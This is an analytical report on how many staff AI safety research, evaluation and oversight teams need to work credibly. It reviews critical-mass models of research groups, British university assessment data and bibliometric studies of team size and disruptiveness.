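# The minimum effective size of AI safety research and evaluation teams

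## What a minimum team size would mean

Governments, companies and charities fund teams that study advanced artificial intelligence (AI), test it, or oversee the firms that build it. The minimum effective size of such a team is the smallest number of people who can do a given task credibly. The question of size usually comes up when a funder is deciding whether to pay for ten people, thirty, or two hundred. If ten are too few to do sound work, the money would be better spent on a larger team that already exists. If ten are enough, a small country has good reason to start its own team.

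American states have recently added to the demand for such teams. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list an Illinois law that requires large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, and a Connecticut pilot in which the state can choose up to five outside bodies to assess AI systems. They write that such bodies may range from an established firm to an individual consultancy. Whether one consultant would be enough depends on the work required.

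### Research, evaluation and oversight

Safety researchers try to make AI systems safer and to explain why those systems behave as they do. Some study the inner workings of models, and others work out what a developer would have to show before anyone should believe that a system is safe. A team can choose a question that suits the people it has. Cohen (1991), in *Size, Age and Productivity of Scientific and Technical Research Groups*, reports a common view among scientists that the right size for a group is whatever its kind of research requires. For example, a handful of people may be enough for theory but not for running a particle accelerator.

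An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and benchmarking (scoring it on a fixed set of tasks) among the methods. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In a pre-deployment test, which takes place before the developer releases the model to the public, the team chooses neither what it tests nor the deadline, and it needs a wide range of skills. Kalkar and colleagues list skills ranging from adversarial testing and data analysis to interviewing and knowledge of the field in which people will use the system.

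Government regulators use such evidence to make demands on companies. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) notes that the European Union's AI Office can request information from developers and impose sanctions. This work requires lawyers and case officers as well as testers. The workload depends on how many companies and duties the law covers, and a regulator must keep overseeing each company even when the relevant expert is on leave.

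Many of the government teams are AI safety institutes, meaning government bodies set up to study and test advanced AI, whatever they are now called. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical bodies without regulatory powers. It lists their relatively small size as an advantage because it spared them complicated procedures. It also reports that Britain's institute had published substantial evaluations by 2024, while Japan's planned to draw on other countries' research and had ruled out doing its own. Safety institutes may therefore need very different numbers of people.

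### Five tests of credible work

A minimum team size makes sense only relative to a standard, and no official one exists. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the field still lacks both the criteria and the institutions to certify AI evaluators. This report judges the cases that follow by five tests and gives an example of a team that fails each one.

1. The findings hold up when someone checks them. A team fails if outsiders repeat its experiment and trace the alarming score to a fault in the scoring software.
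2. The findings arrive before the decision they serve. A team fails if its report on a model's hacking ability appears a week after the model's release.
3. The findings cover the risks in the team's remit. A team responsible for biological and cyber risks fails if it employs no biologist and reports on cyber alone.
4. The work does not depend on one person staying. A team fails if testing stops when its only infrastructure engineer leaves for an AI company.
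5. The team can report its findings even when they are unwelcome. A team fails if its contract lets the developer block publication.

Parts of this list have support in the literature. Adan and colleagues treat three conditions as necessary for independent evaluation: freedom to judge and publish without undue influence, the ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep assessing over time. Timeliness and coverage matter because somebody has to act on the results. In September 2026 the British House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the country's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee called the meeting central to concluding an inquiry. Too few staff could cause a delay like that, but so could poor scheduling.

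Since a team has to pass all five tests, its minimum effective size is the largest of the five separate minimums. If checking each other's results takes three people but covering the remit takes twelve, the minimum is twelve. If a team fails a test for a reason that hiring cannot fix, such as a developer's veto over publication, no minimum exists.

A minimum team size might be estimated from the risk that departures leave a risk area, such as biology or cyber, with nobody able to do its work. Suppose, for illustration, that a team covers four risk areas with separate specialists for each, that each specialist has a one-in-five chance of leaving during the year, independently of the others, and that the team cannot replace anyone within the year. With one specialist per area, the chance that at least one area loses all its specialists is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. With two per area it is 1 −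 (1 − 0.2²)⁴, or about 15%, and with three it is about 3%. The minimum is therefore four, eight or twelve specialists, depending on how much risk of a gap the funder will accept. Departures may also cluster, as when a company hires several colleagues at once, and then even a team of twelve would be more likely to have a gap than this calculation suggests.

The same team could lower its minimum size by taking on less work. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators for defined categories of work, and letting small evaluators form a consortium or hire specialist subcontractors as long as one lead organization stays accountable.

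### Steps, bends and smooth curves

The relation between size and results could take several shapes, and they give the funder different advice.

If effectiveness is a step function of team size, only teams above a certain size achieve anything useful. A plot of many teams by size would show failures on the left and successes on the right, with little in between, and extra money or talent would not make the small teams useful. Of the possible shapes, only a step would make a team of ten a complete waste. A step is also the easiest shape to refute, because a single team of eight that passes all five tests on a task rules out any step above eight for that task.

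If the relationship has a bend, results improve as teams grow to a breakpoint, then improve slowly or not at all, so two straight lines fit the data better than one. *Funding Research Excellence* (University Alliance, 2011), a study of British research units, reports that performance may rise with size among the smaller units but does not rise further above a threshold. Some small and middling units did as well as the largest. Kenna and Berche's critical-mass model, in *Managing research quality*, also has a bend. Although "critical mass" sounds like a step, the breakpoint is the size above which growth brings little or no further gain. A funder who mistakes it for a minimum could close teams that work.

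If output rises smoothly with team size, no size marks a threshold. In the simplest case output is proportional to size, so output per person is the same in small and large teams. Cohen reviewed studies of research groups from several countries and concluded that proportionality fit the evidence best. He found no reliable evidence of a size at which output per person peaks. He also explained how a funder should divide a fixed budget in each case. The funder should put everyone in one group if large groups produce more per person, and support many small groups if small ones do. An S-shaped curve, which is a softened step, favours medium-sized groups. If output is proportional to size, the division doesn't affect total output, and the funder can decide on other grounds.

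An apparent threshold can also come from an arithmetic error. One of the studies Cohen reworked, by Qurashi, advised keeping most government laboratories in Pakistan below 100 scientists and their sections below 30. Its early figures, from when the laboratories were small, each covered two years of publications, while the later ones covered one. Qurashi had apparently not adjusted for this, which made the small laboratories look far more productive per head. When Cohen converted the figures to yearly rates, output was proportional to size.

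Cohen's result does not settle the question for AI safety. Most of the studies counted papers, and a group half the size that publishes half as many papers is just as productive per person, but half of a pre-deployment test may be worth much less than half of a whole one. Teams too small to survive also tend to disappear from the data, or never start, so evidence is thinnest at the sizes where a threshold would show. Size can also be measured in funding instead of people. *Research groups*, an article on how big such groups should be, describes an analysis of American biomedical laboratories in which the number of papers rose with funding up to about $750,000 a year per laboratory and then fell. The analysis leaves open how many scientists that money should pay for.

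### Fixed costs and minimum efficient scale

Economists have a similar-sounding idea, the minimum efficient scale. Open University's *Long-run costs and economies of scale* defines it as the level of output at which a firm's average cost first reaches its lowest point. A firm below that scale can still make the product, but it pays more for each unit than its larger rivals. A minimum effective size is different because a team below it cannot do the work to the required standard at any cost per unit.

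The distinction matters because evaluation teams have high fixed costs, which barely change with the number of evaluations they run. In *A2 Micro*, Riley (2011) associates high fixed costs with plenty of scope to lower the cost per unit by producing more. Suppose a team spends £2 million a year before it tests anything and another £200,000 on each evaluation. Each evaluation then costs £1.2 million in total if the team runs two a year, £400,000 if it runs ten and £250,000 if it runs forty. The team that runs two spends the most on each, but its evaluations may still be sound.

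Secure computing is one of these costs. The team needs machines to run tests on, a safe place for companies' confidential information, and security staff to protect it. Some tests also touch on national security, which, as Variengien and Martinet note, may restrict them to government bodies with authority to handle sensitive material. Agreements with developers are another cost. The team needs legal staff to negotiate what it may see, when it may see it and what it may publish, and this takes much the same effort whether the agreement covers one model or several. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like access before release. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. The team also needs test infrastructure, which includes the task sets and the software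 that runs and scores them.

Fixed costs create a true minimum when they use up the budget. If a funder pays for ten people and six must handle contracts, security and machines, the remaining four may be too few to do the testing in the team's remit. But a team can reduce some of these costs. Kalkar and colleagues would accept written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations from a small evaluator where a large one would need a compliance department. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a new team doesn't have to build its own. DSIT (2026), the British science and technology ministry that houses AISI, calls Inspect an international reference point.

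A team that borrows another team's computers saves money but may lose some say over what gets tested, which would affect whether it can publish unwelcome results. Adan and colleagues found that in the joint testing exercises of the international network of institutes, the members that led an exercise also ran the models.

### How headcounts mislead

Comparisons of teams depend on staff figures, and organizations count their staff in different ways. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international guide to research statistics, separates researchers, technicians and supporting staff by the tasks they perform, whatever their job titles. For AI teams, the useful distinction is between technical staff (the researchers and engineers who build, run or analyse tests) and everyone else. An organization with sixty staff, forty of them lawyers and policy officers, has twenty people who can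 work on a test. When a source gives only the total staff, that figure is an upper limit on the number of technical staff.

The manual also distinguishes heads from full-time equivalents, which measure the share of working time a person spends on research. A professor who advises a team one day a week counts as one head but a fifth of a full-time equivalent. Five such professors may give excellent specialist cover, but few of them will be available when a developer sends a model and wants comments within a few days.

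Announcements often give the number of posts a government has authorised, which shows what it has budgeted for, not how many people are in post and able to run tests. A recruitment target is even weaker evidence of a team's size. Every figure also needs a date, because young teams change quickly. Britain's science ministry had one AI researcher in June 2023, and its AI Safety Institute (AISI) says it had over 30 technical researchers within a year.

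Secondees, who are on loan from another employer, and contractors make a team's size hard to measure. A team that leaves them out looks smaller than it is, but if the lender and the borrower both include them, the same person is counted twice, which the OECD manual warns against. The manual also allows for a research unit staffed entirely from outside. Such a unit might produce excellent findings one year and have nobody left who understands them the next. The British government has said that it wants to move from contingent labour to lasting in-house capability. Mian (2026), the science ministry's most senior civil servant, argued in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* that this may require exempting some early talent programmes from headcount limits. Limits on employees can make a team rely on contractors, so its actual workforce may be larger and less stable than a low official count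 suggests.

The last mistake is to confuse a team with the organization around it. Wallmark and colleagues, whose data Cohen reanalysed, studied research on a semiconductor effect and treated all 125 authors at IBM as a single team. With a government institute, it is as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook the support a team gets from the rest of government. Under the OECD's rules, an accountant who works only for one research project counts towards its staff, but a ministry's general accounts branch does not, so a team inside a ministry looks smaller than a charity that has to employ its own accountant. A government team may also get help from scientists outside it. A 2025 letter from DSIT describes AISI's staff working closely with the government's defence laboratory on the scientific capabilities of AI, and drawing on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. An independent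 group with the same headcount as AISI would therefore have less capacity.

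## Group size and research quality in British universities

In the early 2000s, British research funding was becoming concentrated in a few universities that already had most of it. Harrison (2003), in *Does High-Quality Research Require "Critical Mass"?*, described the official justification that world-class research needs a critical mass of people and that only a few leading universities have it. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *The extensive nature of group quality*, tried to quantify this critical mass. As physicists, they treated a research group much like a material whose properties come from interactions between its particles. Across their papers, the critical masses, which they derived by calculating where to place new staff, range from two people or fewer in pure mathematics to more than twenty in medical sciences and business studies.

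### Individuals, pairs and subgroups

The model starts with a group of N researchers whose average individual strength is a. Individual strength reflects talent, teaching load, equipment, outside collaborators and the university's reputation. If colleagues had no effect on each other, the group's total strength would be aN. Quality, which Kenna and Berche define as strength per head, would then equal a regardless of group size.

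They then add something for every pair of colleagues who exchange ideas. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so three people make three pairs, ten make 45 and twenty-five make 300. If each pair adds b on average, the strength of the group is

S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

and quality per head is

s = a + b(N − 1)/2.

Each new member therefore raises quality per head by b/2, because each existing member has one more colleague to learn from, even though their own talent stays the same.

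Nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of people. At the breakpoint, the group becomes too large for everyone to deal with everyone else, and it splits into subgroups. Suppose each subgroup has m members. A researcher now has m − 1 close colleagues however large the whole group becomes, and further growth helps only through exchanges between subgroups. If each pair of subgroups adds c, quality per head becomes

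s = a + b(m − 1)/2 + c(N/m − 1)/(2m).

Above the breakpoint, each new member raises quality by c/(2m²), where m is the number of people in a subgroup and c is the value of a link between two subgroups. If subgroups have ten members, and a link between two subgroups is worth as much as a link between two people, each new member raises quality one hundredth as much as below the breakpoint.

*Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015), a later restatement, compares the breakpoint to Dunbar's number, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can keep up about 150 stable relationships. The comparison is loose, because the paper's breakpoints range from four or fewer in pure mathematics to almost fifty in business studies, and mathematicians can presumably keep up as many relationships as business scholars. If the breakpoint is a limit on collaboration, it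 must depend heavily on how people in a field work.

### Where one more person adds most

Kenna and Berche next ask which group should get one extra researcher to increase the field's total strength the most.

Suppose quality per head is 20 + N, where N is the group's size, up to a breakpoint of 25 people, and stays at 45 above it. A group's strength is its quality per head times N, so a group of ten has a quality of 30 and a strength of 300. An eleventh member raises the quality to 31 and the strength to 341, a gain of 41. The newcomer contributes 31 of this, and the ten existing members improve by one point each. One more person raises the strength of a group of thirteen from 429 to 476, a gain of 47. A group already above the breakpoint gains 45, because the newcomer works at the usual quality and nobody else improves. An extra person therefore adds more to a group of thirteen than to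 a group above the breakpoint, but less to a group of ten.

Adding a person to a group of twelve produces the same gain as adding one to a large group. For very small additions, such as a few hours of someone's time, the gains are equal at a size of 12.5, which is half the breakpoint. Kenna and Berche call this size the critical mass. A new member of a group below the breakpoint contributes their own work and also improves everyone else's, so the gain from adding someone rises twice as fast as quality per head and reaches the large-group level at half the size.

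Nothing special happens to the quality of the work at that size. In the example, a group of twelve has a quality of 32 and a group of thirteen has 33.

The cutoff also depends on how many people the funder is placing, so a group below critical mass may be a poor place for one extra person but an excellent place for fifteen. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, lower the cutoff by half the number of recruits when several are placed at once. With fifteen posts to fill, it drops from 12.5 to 5. Fifteen recruits would add 825 to the group of ten, bringing it up to the breakpoint, but only 675 to a large group.

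In the example, ten people would have a strength of 300 as a new group but would add 450 to a large one. A new group would need 25 people to match what they would add to a large group. On these numbers, a funder who starts a separate team of ten gives up a third of the strength those people could have added by joining a large group.

### Evidence from the 2008 assessment

Kenna and Berche tested the model on the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), in which panels of experts graded the work of British university departments and the government used the grades to divide up funding. The panels recorded the share of each department's work that fell into each of five grades. Kenna and Berche combined these shares into one score using the weights in the English funding formula. World-leading work counts in full, internationally excellent work counts three sevenths, internationally recognised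 work counts one seventh, and work graded nationally recognised or below counts nothing. A department with 20%, 40% and 30% of its work in the top three grades scores 20 + 17.1 + 4.3, or about 41 out of 100.

Kenna and Berche then plotted each group's score against its size and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimating both slopes and the breakpoint from the data. In applied mathematics they had 45 groups, ranging from a single researcher to just over 80. The breakpoint was 12.5 researchers, with 16 groups below it and 29 above. They did the same for other fields, and later added statistics in *Statistics of statisticians* (2011).

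| Field | Groups | Breakpoint | Critical mass | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | none found, so taken as 4 or less | 2 or less | 29% |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 12.5 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% |
| Statistics and operational research | 29 | 17 | 9 ± 3 | 60% |
| Biology | 51 | 21 | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 54% |
| Physics | 42 | 25 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% |
| Earth sciences, with geography | 90 | 30 | 15.2 ± 1.4 | 66% |
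| Chemistry | 31 | 36 | 18 ± 7 | 62% |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 41 | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 28% |
| Computer science | 81 | 11, 33 or 49 | 5.6 ± 2.4, 16.3 ± 4.3 or 24.6 ± 5.0 | 41%, 43% or 45% |

The order of the fields is plausible, since pure mathematicians often work alone and medical researchers rarely do. The applied mathematics figure is stable. It changed from 6.2 to 6.3 when Kenna and Berche used the 2010 funding weights, which favour world-leading work more strongly, and to 6.1 when they left out the two groups with the highest sizes and scores.

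For computer science, the field closest to testing AI models, three breakpoints fit the 81 departments about equally well, and the resulting critical masses range from fewer than six people to about 25. Kenna and Berche think that computer science is several disciplines with different ways of working. That may be right, since a theorist needs less help than someone building a large system, but the data may also be too scattered to locate a breakpoint. Kenna and Berche left out engineering because they could see no clear pattern in it. Evaluation teams do a good deal of both computer science and engineering, so the figures are least useful for the fields most relevant to funders of AI safety.

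Kenna and Berche's treatment of pure mathematics is also questionable. A single straight line fitted the data best, and they concluded that every group must already be above its breakpoint. A simpler reading is that the field has no breakpoint. If a missing breakpoint also counts as support for the model, it is hard to see what result would count against it.

Another problem with the rule of one half is that it is exact only if quality stops rising at the breakpoint, and in applied mathematics quality continues to rise. *Statistics of statisticians* fits average quality as roughly 5 + 2.5N below the breakpoint and 32 + 0.4N above it, where N is the number of people in the group. On those figures, adding one person to a group of thirty raises its total quality by about 56, and a group below the breakpoint needs roughly ten members to gain as much from one more person. The published critical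 mass is six because Kenna and Berche compared the two lines at the same value of N, even though the large and small groups differ in size. The error is slight in physics, where the upper line is almost flat.

### A corner or a curve

Small groups scored lower on average, but scores did not drop sharply at the critical mass. In statistics, for which Kenna and Berche publish figures for each university, the estimated critical mass is nine. The four groups with between 7 and 8.2 members averaged 31 points, and the seven with between 9 and 10.9 averaged 34. That difference is smaller than the fitted line would predict without any threshold. The four groups with five members or fewer averaged 21, which is about what the line predicts.

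Individual departments varied widely around these averages. Greenwich, with two statisticians, had the same score as Salford, with almost ten, and Nottingham, with nine, outscored Southampton, with 29. In physics, Berche and colleagues note that Lancaster came first with 26 staff, while the largest department, Cambridge, had 141. They state that there is no size below which high-quality research becomes impossible, and describe the critical mass as "not directly perceptible or measurable".

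Kenna and Berche describe groups below critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, but they did not track which departments closed. Their nearest evidence is that no chemistry department in the data had fewer than ten members, from which they infer that most of the small ones had already disappeared. Universities may have closed them because they were too small to do good research, or because laboratories are expensive and the departments had few students. The 2008 grades are not enough to tell which.

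The breakpoint is also less certain than it looks in the table. In the first fit for statistics, quality fell in the largest groups, which had happened in no other field. Kenna and Berche traced the anomaly to a joint entry from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities, argued that it was not one cohesive group, and removed it. The breakpoint was then about 17, but with so few groups the slopes on either side of it were not significantly different (P = 0.2). The slopes for chemistry were not significantly different either.

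In applied mathematics the slopes clearly differ, which rules out a single straight line but not a smooth curve. A logarithmic curve, which flattens gradually, explains 72.8% of the variation, against 74.2% for the two lines, and has one parameter fewer. In statistics, a cubic curve fits slightly better than the two lines. Kenna and Berche prefer the lines because they derived them from an account of how people interact, and because they know of no way to get a critical mass out of the curves. These are reasonable grounds for a physicist building a theory, but for a funder they mean that the critical mass exists only if the two-line model is correct, while the gradual levelling-off is there in either case.

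### Whether size causes quality

Large departments might score higher for reasons other than colleagues exchanging ideas. Strong researchers may prefer to join them, successful departments may win more money and grow, or the panels may favour large departments. Kenna and Berche argue that if any of these were the main cause, quality should keep rising with size, with no breakpoint. They add that breakpoints also appear in fields as different as archaeology and European languages, whose assessors are unlikely to share the same bias.

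This reply overlooks that the effect of selection can level off too. Suppose size has no effect on quality. Good departments score 50 and weak ones score 20, but weak departments lose funding and rarely grow. Good departments make up 40% of those with five members, and their share rises steadily to 100% at twenty-five members and stays there. The average score then rises linearly from 32 to 50 and levels off at twenty-five members. Fitting two lines to these scores would give a sharp breakpoint there and a critical mass of 12.5, even though moving people between departments would not improve anyone's work.

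University Alliance, an association of British universities, commissioned an analysis of eight fields using the same 2008 data. The small departments ranged from poor to excellent, while few of the large ones were poor. The analysts concluded that good small departments attract money and grow, and that bad large ones soon lose money and shrink. Their scatter plots don't prove this, because scores vary more in small departments anyway, where one outstanding or idle researcher has a bigger effect on the average. But the analysts may well be right, and their explanation and Kenna and Berche's account for the levelling-off equally well.

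The benefit of recruitment could level off in a similar way, because a department that has hired twenty of the best people in its field may have to settle for less impressive candidates for the next twenty. Berche and colleagues accept that strong researchers are drawn to large groups, where newcomers have as many close colleagues as they can handle, but they don't think this is the main reason for the difference in quality, a judgement they again base on the breakpoint.

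Shaun Hendy, a New Zealand scientist writing in the NZ Herald, suspected that the marking scale caused the levelling-off. Panels with only a few grades cannot distinguish excellent work from far better work, so the scores of the best departments bunch together. He had found in his own studies of patents that networks of tens of thousands of inventors were more productive than networks of thousands, with no sign of a limit. The scale probably flattened the results a little, but it is unlikely to explain all of the levelling-off. The five largest statistics groups, leaving out the joint entry, averaged 48 points. Since world-leading work counts in full, at most 48% of their work on average can have received the top grade, so the panels could have given them much higher scores.

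Favouritism by the panels is harder to dismiss. Evidence Ltd's *Impact of selective funding of research in England* (2005) summarises a study by Johnes and Taylor of the 1989 assessment, which tested eight possible influences on departments' ratings. Only size was consistently associated with a better rating. In most subjects, the only other influence was how well the rest of the university had done. This could be a halo effect, in which a famous name impresses the assessors, or the result of good libraries and laboratories shared across the university. Spending per researcher had surprisingly little to do with the ratings.

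The link between size and quality is also weaker on measures that don't depend on a panel's opinion. University Alliance found no significant correlation between a department's size and its number of papers per researcher, which was often highest in medium-sized departments. It also found no consistent link between size and citations, though larger departments did have more citations in allied health. Berche and colleagues show that citations are a poor substitute for expert judgement. In physics, for example, citation impact had a correlation of only 0.48 with the panels' scores. Still, if larger groups did much better work, that should show up to some extent in their citations.

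The best test would be to follow the same departments for years and see whether their work improves after they grow. Kenna and Berche's papers, the 2015 restatement and the University Alliance analysis all use the 2008 grades, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kenna and Berche also compared Britain with France and found a similar overall relation between size and quality. But the French assessors graded whole institutions, only ten of which were traditional universities, so the French data could not have revealed a breakpoint.

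### The search for a threshold

Other reviews had looked for a critical mass, meaning a size that separates viable groups from unviable ones. University Alliance's *Selectivity not concentration has driven excellence* (2009) reports that larger groups have more impact in clinical science, that small ones can be effective in engineering and the social sciences, and that mathematics and the humanities have no clear pattern. It found no identifiable threshold, even in the few sciences where volume and quality go together. University Alliance had an interest in this conclusion, since its members stood to lose if the government gave more of the money to the largest departments. But Kenna and Berche, whose model includes a critical mass, also reject the idea of a threshold.

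*Exploring size and agglomeration effects on public research productivity* (Bonaccorsi and Daraio, 2005) found no support for size effects in data from Italy's national research council and France's medical research institute. These were public research institutes with no undergraduates to teach, so they resemble a government AI team more closely than a university department does. The result agrees with Cohen's finding that a group's output is usually proportional to its size.

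Despite this evidence, policy advice still came to include a minimum size. Universities UK's *The future of research* (2010), written by the same consultants who later worked for University Alliance, rejects concentrating money on grounds of scale alone. It notes that groups of about eight often do relatively well, while smaller ones tend to lack resources and larger ones tend to split. It then suggests a possible minimum of eight active researchers per unit, but explains that this is not about the relation between scale and results. Eight is therefore an administrative cutoff, and the consultants had no evidence that quality falls sharply at seven.

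They also considered a cutoff based on quality, which would withdraw core research funding from departments with too little highly graded research. It would have excluded about a fifth of the roughly 2,400 units in the 2008 exercise. This seems the better method for a funder who can judge the work directly, because it would spare the good small departments that a size limit would close.

Jump's *Do too many researchers spoil the outcome?* reports Kenna's view that the best way to improve British research was to enlarge the groups below the breakpoint. Kenna also used the model to explain why two associations of research universities performed about equally well even though one had larger members. He said both tended to have groups above the breakpoint. REF's *Changing research policy*, Coventry University's own account of the impact of Kenna's work, says the work was used by lobbying organisations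 and in parliamentary debate, and credits it with policy changes around the world. Funders who acted on the model were relying on its least supported part, the claim that size causes quality.

### From departments to evaluation teams

The 2008 data mostly counted permanent academics who lead research, so the university figures don't convert directly into staff numbers for an AI team. University Alliance calls these academics principal investigators and explains that they recruit and direct other researchers, most of whom the figures leave out. If each physicist in the data directed two other people, a critical mass of 12.7 would correspond to a working group of about 38. An institute with thirteen technical staff, including junior engineers, is therefore much smaller than a physics department with thirteen principal investigators.

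Universities also chose which researchers to enter, and the panels graded several years of published work, whereas an evaluation team has to rely on its whole staff and finish before a model's release. In Kenna and Berche's model, exchanges between colleagues only add to quality, and the time they take is not counted. That is a fair simplification when a paper can wait another month. But when a team has ten days to test an AI model, meetings take time away from testing, so the best size for urgent work could be below the breakpoint.

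Kenna and Berche's model includes outside collaboration in each researcher's individual strength, so a small group with excellent contacts can have high quality without more members. An evaluation team might likewise make up for its small size by working with a government laboratory or another institute, but the contacts have to be real working relationships. The joint entry from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt had thirty statisticians on paper and scored 31, while seven at St Andrews scored 36. One case proves little, but it is a reason not to count a consortium's combined staff as one team.

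The biggest difference between a university department and an evaluation team is that a department can do well without covering its whole subject. If a physics department loses its only expert on magnetism, it can submit its work on lasers to the RAE instead, and the average quality of its research may even improve. An evaluation team that loses its only biologist still has to report on biological risks. The coverage test can therefore set a minimum team size even where the quality of the work doesn't, and the RAE data offer no way to estimate that minimum.

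Counting pairs also overstates how well a mixed team can check its own findings. Twelve evaluators make 66 pairs, but if the team has three specialists in each of four risk areas, only twelve of those pairs share a specialism. If it has one specialist in each of twelve areas, no pair does, and nobody has the expertise to check a colleague's result in detail.

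## Team size on papers, patents and software

The university figures describe whole departments. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, usually study the team named on a single paper or patent. They can therefore compare millions of teams instead of a few dozen, and examine what kind of work a team does as well as how good it is.

Teams have grown steadily since the 1950s. The average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment can't be the only reason, because the share of social science papers with more than one author also rose, from 17.5% to 51.5%. Team papers also attract more citations. In science and engineering they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Excluding self-citations lowers such ratios by only 5 to 10%. But the ratios compare one author with two or more,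 so they don't show whether thirty people do better than ten.

### Opening a direction or developing one

Two papers can have the same number of citations and have made very different contributions. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, separated the two kinds with the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had designed for patents. If later authors cite a paper but ignore the works it built on, the paper has apparently replaced them and opened a new direction. If later authors cite it alongside those works, it has developed an existing one. The index is

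D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. It runs from −1 (purely developing) to 1 (purely disruptive). Suppose 12 later papers cite only the paper, 4 cite it together with its references, and 24 cite only the references. D is then (12 − 4)/40, or 0.2.

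Good work can have a low score. Wu and colleagues compare two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of how systems such as sand piles organise themselves, and scores 0.86. The other reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Bose and Einstein had predicted in the 1920s. It scores −0.58 because papers that cite it nearly always cite the predictions too, yet it earned Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize.

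Wu and colleagues gathered 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million American patents, and 16 million software projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their main results use only 24 million of the articles, 2.5 million of the patents and 26,900 of the software projects. For software, they counted copying another project's code as a citation and defined the team as the contributors who had made more edits than average.

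As teams grew from one member to fifty, average disruption fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software projects. Among single-author papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of those with ten authors. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their own work took longer to get noticed. Large teams built on recent successes and were cited quickly.

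The drop looks much smaller in the index's own units. Most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), estimates that each additional team member lowers D by 0.00027. The figure is 0.00018 among papers by the same scientist and 0.00017 after also controlling for topic, so roughly two thirds of the effect remains. But at that rate, when a scientist moves from a team of two to a team of ten, D falls by about 0.0014 on a scale two units long.

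Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the difference comes from team size itself, but their controls are not strong enough to establish that. A scientist might write up a speculative idea alone and join nine colleagues to refine a proven method, and both papers could have the same topic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 version that their measure of topic may miss such differences between projects.

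They also found that, among papers that acknowledged money from large government funders, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. This should concern anyone who plans to fund small teams for their originality. Cautious reviewers may have chosen safe projects, or the teams may have felt bound to do what they had proposed.

In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to act like venture capitalists, backing many small, unconnected efforts and accepting that most will fail. That makes sense for exploratory research, where one success can make up for many failures. But it would be a poor way to organise pre-deployment tests, because the decision whether to release a model depends on the test of that model.

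### The dispute over the index

Critics have found two faults in the index. One is that a paper recorded with no references gets the maximum score of 1 from a single citation, because B and R are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 papers that a database listed without references and found that 93 did have them. When they removed papers listed without references, a much-discussed decline in the disruptiveness of science since 1945 disappeared.

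In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defended their 2023 finding that disruptiveness had declined. They found that the critics' data included editorials, obituaries and Dr. Seuss books, which cite nothing, and that average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 when they excluded everything without references. *Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics had given their paper a milder title, in which the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026).

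That argument is about change over time. The same fault could also make solo authors look disruptive if they write more of the editorials, but it doesn't explain the team-size result. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) left out every paper with fewer than five references and still found that the standard index falls as teams grow.

They blame the other fault, that the index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the example above had also cited a well-known work that 160 further papers cite. R rises from 24 to 184, and D falls from 0.2 to 0.04. If three of the twelve papers in F also cite the well-known work, they move to B, and D falls to 0.01. The paper's contribution hasn't changed. Larger teams cite more references, so their scores would be lower even if their work were just as original.

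In 2011 the journal *PNAS* began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format, which provided a natural test. These articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 in the ordinary format, but had similar numbers of authors and citations. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, found that the longer articles had disruption scores closer to zero and that the extra references accounted for the whole difference. They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, allowing for the number of references and citations. Teams of two and teams of 25 differed by only 0.09 standard deviations, in favour of the larger teams.

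In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) reproduced the positive effect using the same method, but argued that it appeared only because Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for five years after publication. When they counted citations for ten years or more, larger teams again scored lower. The effect also reversed when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over five and twenty years, so differences between older and newer papers can't explain the reversal. They attributed it to small teams' work taking longer to gain recognition.

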